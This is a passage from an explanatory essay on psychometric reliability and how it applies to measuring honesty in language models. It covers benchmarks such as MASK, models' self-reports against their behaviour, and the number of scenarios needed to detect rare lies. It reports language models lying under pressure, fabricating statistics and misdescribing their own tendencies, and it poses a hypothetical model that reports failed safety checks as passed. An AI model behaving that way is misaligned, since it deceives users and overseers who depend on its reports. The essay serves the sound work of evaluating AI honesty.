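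The total combines two unrelated traits, so a child who cheats constantly but never lies at home can have the same total as a child who does the opposite. A head teacher who saw only the alpha would probably think the school had measured one trait very well.

Alpha is high because almost every way of splitting the tests in half puts some cheating tests and some lying tests in both halves. If each half has ten of each, the halves correlate at .81, because a child who rarely cheats scores higher on both. The correlation is zero if one half has all the cheating tests and the other has all the lying tests, but that is only one of about 69 billion possible splits, so it has almost no effect on alpha, which averages over all of them.

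Adding more tests makes the misleading figure larger. With 40 tests of each kind, alpha is .93, and the two traits are still unrelated.

The problem also occurs with fewer than 40 items. Cortina calculated alpha for a test made of two unrelated groups of items, with correlations of .30 within each group. Alpha was .45 for six items in total, .65 for 12 and .75 for 18. He also describes a 1977 simulation by Green, Lissitz and Mulaik in which each of ten items depended on two of five unrelated factors. Alpha for the ten items was .81, even though a third of the correlations between them were zero.

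### Telling one trait from several

The table compares this school with two others. All three give 40 tests and get the same alpha, but honesty is a single trait in the first school, while cheating and lying only partly share a trait in the second.

| | One shared trait | Partly shared | Two unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two tests of the same kind | .146 | .20 | .30 |
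| Correlation between a cheating test and a lying test | .146 | .095 | .00 |
| Alpha for all 40 tests | .87 | .87 | .87 |
| Correlation between the cheating total and the lying total | .77 | .40 | .00 |
| Omega hierarchical | .87 | .57 | .00 |

The simplest check is to add up the cheating tests and the lying tests separately and correlate the two totals. In the first school the correlation is .77, which is also the reliability of each total, so correcting for attenuation raises it to 1. In the second school the corrected correlation is about .48, and in the third it is zero.

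This check works only if researchers already know how to group the items. If they don't, they can use *factor analysis* to look for groups in the data. It finds a small number of underlying factors that would reproduce the observed correlations, and estimates each item's *loading* on each factor, which is how strongly the item depends on that factor. In the third school, two factors are enough. Every test has a loading of about .55 on one factor and zero on the other, so two tests of the same kind correlate at about .55 × .55, or .30.

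Cortina recommends checking for a single factor before using alpha to judge the factor's strength, because a single factor can be very weak.

A third check, *omega hierarchical*, combines the two questions. It is the share of the composite's variance that is due to one general factor affecting all the items. The psychometrician Roderick McDonald devised it, and Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues (2005), in *Cronbach's α, Revelle's β, and McDonald's ωH*, gave it its present name. They divide each item's score into four parts: a general factor common to all the items, group factors common to some of them, something specific to that item, and random error. Then

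omega hierarchical = (sum of the loadings on the general factor)² ÷ variance of the composite

In the second school, each test has a loading of about .31 on the general factor. The 40 loadings add up to 12.3, which squared is 152. The variance of the composite is 268, so the general factor accounts for 57 per cent of it (omega hierarchical = .57). The group factors for cheating and lying account for another 31 per cent, and error and variance specific to single tests account for the remaining 12 per cent.

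Revelle and Zinbarg (2009), in *Coefficients Alpha, Beta, Omega, and the GLB*, compare three artificial sets of six items that all have an alpha of .53. Omega hierarchical, the share of variance in the total score that comes from a general factor, was .53 for the set with a single factor, but .05 and .00 for the sets with several factors. Real questionnaires also differ in this share. In *A new lens on wellbeing*, a wellbeing scale tested in India had an alpha of .97 and an omega hierarchical of at least .93. In *Motor action observation evaluation questionnaire*, a scale for people with and without back pain had a respectable alpha of .85, but an omega hierarchical of only .55.

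Estimates of omega hierarchical can be wrong. One method, described by Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues in *Estimating Generalizability to a Latent Variable* (2006), first finds group factors, allowing them to correlate, and then looks for a general factor that would explain those correlations. With only two groups, there is only one correlation, which isn't enough to work out how strongly each group depends on the general factor. According to *Estimating ωh for structures containing two group factors* (2007), the resulting bias is considerable only when items from different groups covary much less than items from the same group. The third school is an extreme case, so the correlation between the two totals is the safer check there.

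Even a high omega hierarchical does not establish a single cause. Suppose fear of being caught and a wish to please adults are unrelated, and each adds .10 to the correlation between every pair of tests. All the correlations will be .20, as if one cause had added .20, and factor analysis will produce one factor. As Cortina points out more generally, a reliable test measures something consistently, but researchers need other evidence to know what it is. For example, they could remove any chance of being caught. If fear was one of the causes, the children it had kept honest should start to cheat.

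### Predicting averages and predicting single acts

The number of causes matters less to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. But how well an average predicts behaviour depends greatly on whether it is used to predict another average or a single act.

Consider *k* tests with a variance of 1 and a correlation of *r* between any two. A new test of the same kind has a covariance of *r* with each of them, and so of *kr* with their sum. Dividing by the standard deviation of the sum gives the correlation:

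correlation with one new test = kr ÷ √(k + k(k − 1)r) = √(r × reliability of the composite)

Reliability cannot exceed 1, so this correlation cannot exceed the square root of *r*. The table gives the results for *r* = .20.

| Tests in the composite | Correlation with another composite of the same length | Correlation with one new test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 4 | .50 | .32 |
| 16 | .80 | .40 |
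| 36 | .90 | .42 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | .45 |

The second column keeps rising because averaging removes luck from both scores. In the third column, averaging removes luck only from the composite, because the new test is still a single observation. Error and whatever is peculiar to that test account for 80 per cent of its variance, and information about the child's general honesty cannot help predict that part.

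If scores follow a bell curve, a teacher could use a child's average on 16 tests to guess whether the child will score in the top or bottom half of the class on one new test, and would be right about 63 per cent of the time. With an unlimited number of past tests, that would rise only to about 65 per cent. But children's averages on the same 16 tests would correlate at about .88 with their averages over the next 100.

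Epstein and Mischel could therefore both be right about these children. Epstein could say that their averages are stable, since the two composites correlate at .80, and Mischel could say that a general measure of honesty correlates at no more than about .40 with what a child does on one occasion. Both figures follow from the same correlation of .20 between single tests, so neither is evidence against the other.

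If Mischel's limit of .30 to .40 is the correlation between a perfectly reliable composite and a single act, the formula implies that single acts correlate with one another at .09 to .16. The average correlations for Newcomb's campers (.14) and the Carleton students (.13) fall within that range.

The limit applies to an average act, and it is higher for acts that depend more on the trait. A researcher can also predict better with a narrower composite if the items form groups. In the school with two unrelated traits, the total of all 40 tests correlates at .37 with a new cheating test, but the total of the 20 cheating tests correlates at .52. The 20 lying tests have zero correlation with the new test, so including them makes the prediction worse.

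### When a mixed composite is useful

A defender of averaging can accept all this and reply that a composite may be useful even if it has several causes. A price index combines the prices of bread and fuel, which may rise for different reasons, and still measures changes in the cost of living. Similarly, an honesty score could summarize how often someone behaves honestly without explaining why.

The mathematics supports this reply. *To Check or Not to Check?*, a 2023 comment on a checklist for questionnaire research, defends Cronbach's original approach, in which the items must represent the pool they come from but need not measure a single dimension. Zinbarg, Revelle and colleagues cite a related proof by McDonald that, if the items are representative, the share of the composite's variance due to all the common factors together equals the squared correlation between the composite and the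 score a person would get on the rest of the pool.

In the school with two unrelated traits, that share is .90. Alpha, at .87, slightly underestimates it, as it usually does when items form groups. The total therefore correlates at about .95, the square root of .90, with a child's score over all the cheating and lying tests the school might have given, even though omega hierarchical is zero. The total is an excellent summary of the child's conduct across those tests, but it is no evidence that a single trait lies behind that conduct.

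The defence holds only if future situations come from the same mix as the ones sampled. The next table shows how well the total of the original 40 tests predicts the total of 40 new ones when the mix changes.

| New tests | One shared trait | Two unrelated traits |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of cheating, 20 of lying | .87 | .90 |
| 30 of cheating, 10 of lying | .87 | .81 |
| 40 of cheating | .87 | .65 |

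If every test measures the same trait, the mix makes no difference. If the tests measure two unrelated traits, the prediction is slightly better as long as the mix stays the same, but gets worse as the new tests become more one-sided. If all the new tests measured a third kind of dishonesty, unrelated to the first two, the correlation would be zero. The original alpha does not indicate which of these cases applies.

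People's circumstances often change in this way. A pupil who leaves school for a job no longer has chances to copy from an answer key, but may have chances to take money or exaggerate expenses. An honesty score measured at school predicts the pupil's conduct at work well only if there is a general factor and it extends to those situations.

Researchers can make a composite less dependent on the mix by sampling many kinds of situation. Cronbach worked out an example in which the general factor accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in each item and a group factor for 50 per cent. If every five items introduce a new group factor, the general factor's share of the composite rises to 44 per cent with 25 items and 76 per cent with 100. But if the items are split between two large groups, its share levels off at about 26 per cent.

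This is a good argument for Epstein's advice to average over different situations as well as different days. Twenty kinds of temptation with five tests each would reveal more about general honesty than two kinds with 50 tests each, although both designs use 100 tests. But the argument depends on whether a general factor exists. If it doesn't, adding new kinds of test only makes the composite a summary of more unrelated habits.

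A mixed composite is also a poor basis for explanation. Cortina accepts that such a total could be useful for practical purposes like selecting applicants, but thinks that nobody could interpret it. Zinbarg, Yovel and colleagues warn that when omega hierarchical is low, people with the same total may have very different profiles, and if the total is related to something else, it is unclear which part of it is responsible. For example, the school might find that pupils with low honesty totals are more likely to drop out. This could be because cheats fall behind in their work, or because children who lie to their parents get less help at home. Separate totals for cheating and lying would help the school decide between these explanations, and it could calculate them from the tests it has already given.

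## Does the argument carry over to language models?

Researchers can ask a language model the same question a thousand times, each time in a fresh conversation, so no memory or mood carries over from one run to the next. Errors on different runs are then unrelated, as the Spearman-Brown formula assumes. That assumption was doubtful for children who took several tests on the same day.

Epstein's arithmetic works for any table of scores, including one that replaces persons with models, situations with scenarios and occasions with runs. His conclusions apply to language models only if these substitutions are justified, and some are better justified than others.

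### Where the comparison breaks down

Running a prompt again changes fewer conditions than testing a person again on another day. A child given a chance to cheat on Monday and again on Thursday has slept differently, sits near different classmates and may have a different reason to cheat. Two runs of a prompt differ only in the model's random choice of words. If a researcher turned this randomness off, nearly every run would give the same answer and stability would be close to 1, even if a small change to the prompt's wording would have reversed the answer. Rewording the prompt is more like testing a person on another day.

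Models are also few, and many are related. Hartshorne and May tested 10,865 pupils, whereas Ren and colleagues' full results for the MASK benchmark cover 32 models. Twenty of those belong to two families, Llama and Qwen. Models in the same family share training data and methods, so the 32 models provide fewer than 32 independent cases.

Deciding what corresponds to a person is even harder, because one model can play many roles. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) gave language models detailed descriptions of invented police officers and asked what each officer would do in various police scenarios. Every scenario offered six courses of action, one for each trait in the HEXACO model of personality, including honesty-humility. The language model chose the honesty-humility option in 32 per cent of scenarios without a persona and in 21 per cent on average with one. The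 rate was below 32 per cent for all eight types of officer.

Other settings also affect how honest a model is. When Ren and colleagues added an instruction to be honest, the honesty score of Llama 2 7B improved by 12.2 per cent. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to become more honest if they had to reason before answering. A claim about a model's honesty is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the role, the instructions and the amount of reasoning. For most practical purposes, the natural counterpart of a person is the whole system that people use, so if two companies give the same model different instructions, the resulting systems would count as two closely related subjects.

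### Rank order and honesty rate

An evaluator may want to know whether models rank in the same order across different kinds of scenarios, or how often one particular model is honest. These questions are easy to confuse because the same scores can be used for both. The table shows invented honesty rates for two groups of three models.

| Model | Honesty rate when under pressure to deny facts | Honesty rate when under pressure to invent statistics |
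|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% |
| B | 80% | 50% |
| C | 70% | 40% |
| D | 90% | 92% |
| E | 91% | 90% |
| F | 92% | 91% |

Models A, B and C keep the same order in both kinds of scenario, so their correlation is 1, but each is honest 30 points less often in the second kind. Someone choosing between A and C can rely on the ranking, but would be badly wrong to expect A to be honest 90 per cent of the time when writing about statistics. Models D, E and F change order, and their correlation is −.50, but no rate moves by more than two points. A company that uses E can expect it to be honest about 90 per cent of the time in both kinds of scenario, although nothing lasting distinguishes E from D and F.

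A trait in Epstein's sense is a stable difference between subjects, so only the ranking of models is relevant to whether they have one. A single model's honesty rate is an average over a pool of scenarios, and it would make sense even if no other model existed.

The lie rate depends heavily on the pool of prompts. Ren and colleagues selected prompts that lead models to lie, and one condition for including an item was that a model had answered it deceptively. A lie rate of 27 per cent on these items therefore doesn't mean that a model lies in 27 of every 100 ordinary conversations. The ranking of models could still hold there, but only if the models that lie most under pressure also lie most without it, which is a claim about consistency across situations.

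### Twenty-five models describe themselves

The best evidence on the stability of differences between models is a questionnaire study, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026). Contreras wrote 300 items about habits typical of language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers, always in a fresh conversation. Factor analysis produced five scales: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. None measures honesty, so the study is only indirect evidence about honest behaviour.

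Cronbach's alpha for the five scales ranged from .93 to .97. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies an average correlation between items of about .45 to .59, compared with .13 between the conscientious behaviours at Carleton College. These correlations are not strictly comparable, because Contreras averaged each item over 30 runs and kept only the 100 items that fitted the factors well, much as makers of intelligence tests do. All of his items were also statements about oneself in a single format.

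| What Contreras compared across the 25 models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same questions on different runs | at least .965 |
| Direct questions and scenario questions about the same tendencies | −.07 on average |
| Self-descriptions and human ratings of behaviour | .09 on average |
| Human ratings and ratings by other language models | .51 on average |

The correlation between runs measures temporal stability, as does the correlation between a child's truthfulness to teachers in October and in November. A model whose answers describe it as cautious in one set of runs gives similar answers in the next, but the correlation would be just as high if those answers were unrelated to the model's behavior.

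Some items asked the models how far they agreed with a statement about themselves, while others described a situation and offered four responses. The two forms ranked the models in unrelated ways, even when they concerned the same tendency. Each tendency had only five scenario items, so unreliable scores may have lowered the correlation, but they probably didn't reduce a strong one to zero.

Contreras then compared the self-descriptions with behaviour. Each model answered 20 everyday requests five times. Three language models rated all 2,500 replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. Self-descriptions and human ratings had an average correlation of .09 (95 per cent confidence interval −.07 to .18), so even a moderate average relationship is unlikely.

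Epstein usually explains a low correlation by saying that researchers compared a good questionnaire with a single act. That explanation does not fit well here, because both measures were averages and the human ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations were still between −.18 and .26. The fifth, for verbosity, was .40 before correction and .71 after, though its interval also includes zero.

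The result for guardedness is the most informative because people rated this trait most reliably. The models' descriptions of their own guardedness correlated with the human ratings at −.14. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it close to the average, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than other models, but people found it slightly more guarded than most.

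If a model's description of its own caution is such a poor guide to how cautious it is, its general claims to be honest are probably poor evidence too. Asking about one particular answer may work better. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it a question designed to take it out of its role, and its answers about whether it had lied matched the researchers' verdicts in 83.6 per cent of cases.

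Contreras's study also suggests that language models may share a bias that affects their ratings when they act as judges. For responsiveness, models' self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings of the same replies. Contreras treats this result as only suggestive because 25 models are too few to rule out chance. If language models do share a bias, averaging ratings from more of them will not remove it. MASK limits the risk by using its judging model only to identify what each answer claims, then comparing the claims automatically.

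### Running the same scenario again

Yuan and colleagues studied how easily a model's answer changes. They gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something, such as whether an employee should correct a manager who praises them for a teammate's work when the truth would cost them a pay rise. The models had to recommend the honest or the deceptive option, so the study measures whether they advise deception, not whether they lie themselves. When they answered without reasoning, the models favoured honesty in about 80 per cent of cases.

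Yuan and colleagues then ran each dilemma five times with reasoning and grouped the results by the first answer. Deceptive answers changed to honest ones much more often than the reverse. The same happened when they reworded the dilemma. They conclude that deception is an unstable state from which a model easily returns to honesty.

Part of this asymmetry is arithmetic. Suppose a model is honest in 80 of 100 scenarios on the first run and deceptive in 20. The two runs are interchangeable, so on average as many scenarios switch from honest to deceptive as switch the other way. If eight switch in each direction, 40 per cent of the deceptive answers change but only 10 per cent of the honest ones. A model that was deceptive in 80 scenarios would show the opposite pattern, because the same number of switches is a larger share of the rarer answer.

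Other evidence in the study depends less on how common each answer is. Yuan and colleagues took the model's internal states at the end of two chains of reasoning that had reached the same answer, and moved step by step from one state to the other. In Gemma 3 12B, the model lost confidence in the answer at some point along about one in six paths between deceptive states, but along none of the paths between honest states. In Qwen 3 4B, the two kinds of path differed only after the researchers added random noise, so the evidence that deception is generally unstable is still modest.

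In the example, the honesty rate is 80 per cent on both runs, but in two-fifths of the scenarios where the model deceives on the first run, it is honest on the second. A single run of each scenario can therefore give a fair estimate of the overall rate and still be a poor guide to which scenarios lead the model to deceive.

Lies on MASK were more repeatable than this example might suggest. Ren and colleagues ran each prompt ten times and counted the share of scenarios with at least one lie. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the share rose from 26.6 per cent on one run to 42.1 per cent over ten. It would have stayed at 26.6 per cent if the model had always lied in the same scenarios, and reached about 95 per cent if every scenario had carried the same 26.6 per cent risk on each run. The actual figure is much closer to 26.6 per cent, so most of this model's lies recurred in the same scenarios.

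The ranking of models was stable too. Across the 29 models with both scores, the lie rate on one run correlated at about .93 with the share of scenarios that produced a lie in ten runs. But both scores came from the same scenarios, so this again shows temporal stability, not whether the ranking would hold in other scenarios.

### Do the same models lie in every kind of scenario?

MASK could help to answer this question because its roughly 1,500 items fall into six scenario families.

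| Scenario family | What the model is under pressure to do |
|---|---|
| Known facts | Misstate a widely documented fact |
| Situation-provided facts | Tell the user a false story about facts in its private instructions |
| Doubling down | Stand by a falsehood it has already told |
| Fabricated statistics | Invent or alter figures |
| Continuations | Carry on a draft that contains falsehoods |
| Disinformation generation | Write misinformation on request |

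For situation-provided facts, Ren and colleagues skip the neutral questions about the model's belief, because its instructions already contain the truth.

Across all the models, no family of scenarios produced a disproportionate share of the lies. Ren and colleagues reasonably infer that pressure can make models lie in many settings. But similar averages don't show that the same models lie in each family. Suppose two models lie in 70 per cent of scenarios about statistics and 10 per cent of those about doubling down, while two others do the reverse. Both families then have an average lie rate of 40 per cent, but the correlation between the models' lie rates in the two families is −1. If the first two models instead lied in 70 per cent of scenarios in both families and the other two in 10 per cent, the averages would be the same but the correlation would be +1.

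Ren and colleagues do not report how scores in the different families correlate across models. Anyone who calculated these correlations would have to allow for some overlap, since the doubling-down scenarios extend the known-facts ones, and for differences in knowledge. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models, lied on only 13.1 per cent of items, the lowest rate in the full results, but was openly honest on only 13.9 per cent. On most of the rest it evaded the question or had no settled belief to contradict. Small models could therefore rank as honest across the families because they know little, and the resulting correlations would look like evidence of an honesty trait.

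The MASK paper reports one correlation between two different measures of honesty. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between many possible outcomes, including honest ones, such as returning a lost wallet, and dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. The more a model preferred the honest outcomes, the less it lied on MASK, with a correlation of −.52. This is much stronger than the link between self-description and behaviour in Contreras's study, perhaps because choosing between specific outcomes is a better measure than agreeing with general statements. Model size might also explain some of the correlation, because larger models lied more on MASK and may have had different preferences.

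These results date from early 2025. More recently, *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on 334 MASK items from the known-facts and disinformation families. It also tested them on the 300 scenarios in DeceptionBench, which involve pressure or conflicting motives, and on 100 ethical decisions from ThoughtCrime. Another language model read each model's reasoning and answer and flagged deception, so the figures are not comparable with ordinary MASK scores.

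| Test and instruction | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptionBench, neutral instruction | .47 | .11 | .57 |
| MASK, neutral instruction | .27 | .08 | .22 |
| MASK, told to answer falsely | .67 | .73 | .82 |
| ThoughtCrime, told to answer falsely | .89 | .99 | .93 |

GPT-OSS-20B deceived least on both tests when the instruction was neutral, while the other two models swapped ranks. Three models are too few for a useful correlation. If the rankings were random, the same model would have the lowest rate on both tests one time in three. When the instruction asked for a false answer, GPT-OSS-20B no longer had the lowest rate on MASK and had the highest on ThoughtCrime. This change in ranking resembles the if-then profiles of the children at summer camp, though a high rate under such an instruction may reflect obedience more than a tendency to deceive.

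In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested more models, giving 16 of them logic puzzles about which people can contact one another. They report that two deception scores were highly correlated. One score measures whether a model's mistakes lean in a particular direction, and the other measures how often it fails a hard question after showing that it can answer a simpler, related one. However, both scores come from the same puzzles, and for most models both rise as the puzzles get harder. The correlation is therefore more like agreement between two halves of one test than consistency across different kinds of scenario.

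Results from the dilemmas of Yuan and colleagues hint that models respond differently to the same scenarios. For each model, the researchers listed the scenarios in which reasoning changed its answer from deceptive to honest. For an average pair of models, only 17 per cent of the scenarios on either list were on both. This overlap is small, but not necessarily smaller than chance would produce. If reasoning had changed each model's answers in a random tenth of the scenarios, the overlap would have been about 5 per cent.

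The correlations with the largest samples come from Yost and colleagues, but those samples consist of personas. Among 500 personas, those that more often chose the honesty-humility option tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions (correlation −.44). In a separate analysis of 1,504 personas of a single model, Qwen2.5-7B, how often a persona chose that option correlated at −.12 with its honesty-humility score on a self-report questionnaire.

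Neither figure is good evidence that honesty is inconsistent. Ren and colleagues argue that TruthfulQA mostly measures accuracy. The police scenarios also force a choice, so a persona that picks the conscientious option more often must pick the others less often. Conscientious options made up 56 per cent of all choices, and the personas that favoured them did better on TruthfulQA. The negative correlation may therefore show only that conscientious personas gave more accurate answers.

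The personas behaved consistently from run to run, with reliabilities above .86 for all six traits. But as in the other studies, this consistency came from repeating the same scenarios. Across all the answers, differences between personas accounted for about 4 per cent of the variance and differences between scenarios for 39 per cent.

A strong correlation across personas would show that roles which make a model more honest on one test also make it more honest on another. A company could use that to decide which role to give its model. To decide which model to trust, it would need correlations across models, because even a strong correlation across personas would not show that some models are generally more honest than others.

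## How many scenarios an honesty evaluation needs

The number of scenarios an honesty evaluation needs depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. With 100 scenarios, an evaluator can usually estimate one model's honesty rate to within about eight percentage points. The evaluator can also use them to rank models, but the ranking will be good only if the models differ widely in honesty. An evaluator with 100 scenarios will probably miss a lie that a model tells once in a thousand conversations.

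### One model's honesty rate

Suppose a model lies in 20 per cent of a large pool of possible scenarios, so its honesty rate is 80 per cent. An evaluator who draws 100 scenarios may by chance pick too many that lead this model to lie. The model may also lie in a scenario on one run and not on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a larger pool and separates these two sources of error:

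variance of the average = scenario variance ÷ scenarios + run variance ÷ (scenarios × runs of each)

Scenario variance measures how much the model's chance of lying varies between scenarios. Run variance measures how much its answers to the same scenario vary between runs. Each is a *variance component*, the part of the total variance that comes from one source.

If a lie scores 1 and an honest answer 0, a single run has a total variance of .20 × .80, or .16. Suppose two runs of the same scenario correlate at .6 across the pool. Scenario variance is then .6 × .16 = .096, and run variance is the remaining .064. The *standard error* is the square root of the variance of the average, and it measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate.

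| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 100 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

About 95 per cent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. With 100 scenarios run once, the evaluator would therefore usually get a lie rate between 12 and 28 per cent. With 1,000 scenarios, the range narrows to 17.5 to 22.5 per cent.

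Running 100 scenarios ten times each takes as many runs as running 1,000 scenarios once, but it is only as precise as running 156 scenarios once. This is because repeats average out the run variance without reducing the scenario variance. Repeats are still worthwhile if new scenarios take a lot of work to write, or if the evaluator wants to know which scenarios lead the model to lie.

A correlation of .6 is plausible for lies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's MASK results for one run and for ten imply a correlation of about .7 between runs, if its chances of lying follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for probabilities that vary. Repeats would help even less at .7 than at .6.

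The correlation can be very different for other behaviour. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Their variance components imply that one model's runs of the same prompt would correlate at about .82 for the originality of the ideas but only .31 for the number of ideas. An evaluator should therefore measure run variance for the behaviour being tested instead of borrowing a figure from another test.

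Miller advises against turning off the randomness in the model's choice of words, because this changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. A model with a 60 per cent chance of lying in some scenario might then lie every time, and one with a 40 per cent chance might never lie. In one of Miller's examples, the change moves the average score from 67 to 75 per cent. In another, the average stays the same, but the result is as uncertain as a single ordinary run, and repeats can no longer reduce the error.

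An evaluator needs about 250 scenarios, each run once, to estimate a lie rate near 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points. Getting within 3 points takes about 680 scenarios, and getting within 1 point takes more than 6,000, because halving the error takes four times as many scenarios.

Comparing two models takes fewer scenarios if both answer the same ones. If two models answer separate sets of 1,000 scenarios and each lies in about 20 per cent of them, the difference between their lie rates has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. If they answer the same 1,000 scenarios and their scores correlate at .5, the standard error falls to 1.3 points. A 3-point difference would then be hard to attribute to chance, but with separate scenarios it would not be.

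### Scenarios in families

These calculations assume that the evaluator draws each scenario independently. Researchers usually write scenarios in families, as with MASK's six kinds of pressure, and a model that invents one statistic is more likely to invent the next. The formula then needs another term:

variance of the average = family variance ÷ families + scenario variance within families ÷ scenarios + run variance ÷ (scenarios × runs of each)

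Suppose the scenario variance of .096 splits into .016 between families and .080 within them. The model's lie rate then varies across families with a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The table shows what this implies for 1,000 scenarios, each run once.

| Families | Scenarios in each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 20 | 2.2 points |
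| 10 | 100 | 4.2 points |

A thousand scenarios in ten families give a slightly less precise estimate than 100 unrelated ones. An evaluator who treated all thousand as unrelated would report a standard error of 1.3 points when the correct figure is 4.2.

Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the standard error tripled once the calculation allowed for questions that share a passage. For RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only about 10 per cent, so the effect of grouping questions depends on how similarly a model answers related ones.

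Whether the family term is needed also depends on what the evaluator claims. An evaluator who wants only the average over MASK's six kinds of pressure can drop it, because the test includes all six. But if the six are meant to represent every kind of pressure a model might face, the standard error in this example cannot fall below 5.2 points, however many scenarios each family contains. Calling a model "80 per cent honest" without naming the kinds of pressure implies the broader claim.

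### Ranking several models

Even precise honesty rates can produce an unreliable ranking if the models' rates are close together. *Generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, addresses this problem and handles several sources of error at once. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) explain in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* that classical test theory has a single error term, while generalizability theory has separate variance components for raters, tasks and occasions. Researchers estimate these components in a generalizability study, then use them in a decision study to project how reliable the scores would be with other numbers of raters or tasks.

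The Spearman-Brown formula covers the special case with one source of error. With several sources, reliability is still the share of the variance that reflects real differences between models.

If a group of models has honesty rates near 90 per cent, the score on each scenario has a variance of about .90 × .10, or .09. If all of that variance counts as error, an average over 100 scenarios has an error variance of about .0009. The reliability of that average then depends on how much the models differ in honesty.

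| Standard deviation of the models' true honesty rates | Reliability with 100 scenarios | Scenarios needed for reliability .80 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | .92 | 36 |
| 5 points | .74 | 144 |
| 2 points | .31 | 900 |
| 1 point | .10 | 3,600 |

With 100 scenarios, each model's honesty rate has a standard error of 3 points in every row, which is small compared with a 10-point difference between models but large compared with a 2-point difference. Low reliability may therefore mean only that the models are about equally honest. If so, a company choosing between them loses little by ignoring the ranking.

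Counting all the variance as error is cautious, because when every model answers the same scenarios, a scenario that makes all of them lie more often does not affect their ranking. If such shared difficulty made up a third of the .09 variance, the evaluator in the third row would need 600 scenarios instead of 900.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) applied the theory to six models and four safety benchmarks, which covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and flattery of the user. Each model answered directly and through three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work, for example by splitting a task into parts. An overall safety score had a reliability of .25, mainly because models did well on one benchmark and badly on another. This inconsistency accounted for about 59 per cent of the random variance. Even with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds, the projected reliability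 was .51.

The 95 per cent confidence interval for that reliability ran from 0 to .88, even though the main study included 60,112 scored answers. More answers from the same six models would hardly narrow it, because there would still be only six models and four benchmarks to compare. The study shows that a large number of answers does not guarantee a dependable ranking, but it does not show how consistent honesty is, because none of the benchmarks tests lying under pressure.

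### When a single lie matters

Suppose a model lies in none of 300 independent scenarios. The formula for the standard error then gives zero, because the scores do not vary. But the model may still lie occasionally. If its true lie rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no lie in *n* independent scenarios is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that lies 1 per cent of the time has a .99³⁰⁰, or about .05, chance of telling no lies in 300 scenarios. A clean result therefore rules out lie rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower rates. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that statisticians have known such bounds since the 1930s. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same calculation to find that an upper limit of p requires log(.05) ÷ log(1 − p) clean trials.

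| Lie rate to rule out | Scenarios needed, all without a lie |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The scenarios must be independent. Running each of 30 scenarios ten times gives 300 answers, but if the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, they count as only 30 independent observations. Even if none of the answers is a lie, the true lie rate could then be almost 10 per cent.

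When something rare doesn't appear in a small sample, researchers can easily conclude that it doesn't happen. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes an experiment on how models respond when their tools occasionally fail. At the three lowest failure rates, there were too few trials, and no tool failed in any of 90 groups of them. On a graph, this would have looked just like the sharp drop in the models' responses that the researchers had predicted.

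Rare lies matter when many people use a model, because large-scale use can make improbable events practically certain to happen eventually (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026). At a lie rate of 0.1 per cent, a million conversations would produce about a thousand lies, yet about three in four tests of 300 scenarios would find none.

Even a precise average is the wrong summary when some lies are much more serious than others. Suppose two models each tell five lies in 1,000 scenarios. One praises five bad poems, and the other reports five failed safety checks as passed. Both have an honesty rate of 99.5 per cent, but a power station could not use the second. An evaluator should report serious lies separately from minor ones, giving the number observed and an upper limit on their rate.

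*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to forecast rare events without waiting for them to occur. It estimates the probability that each prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, then uses the highest probabilities to forecast what will happen with many more prompts. This makes sense if a few prompts create most of the risk, but the forecast depends on untested prompts following the same pattern. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also argues that ordinary testing is too imprecise for rare, severe behaviour.

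### Errors by the grader

More scenarios reduce the effect of chance, but they cannot correct a grader that makes the same kind of mistake throughout. If an automatic grader decides whether each answer is a lie, the observed rate depends on its errors:

observed lie rate = share of lies caught × true lie rate + share of honest answers wrongly flagged × true honesty rate

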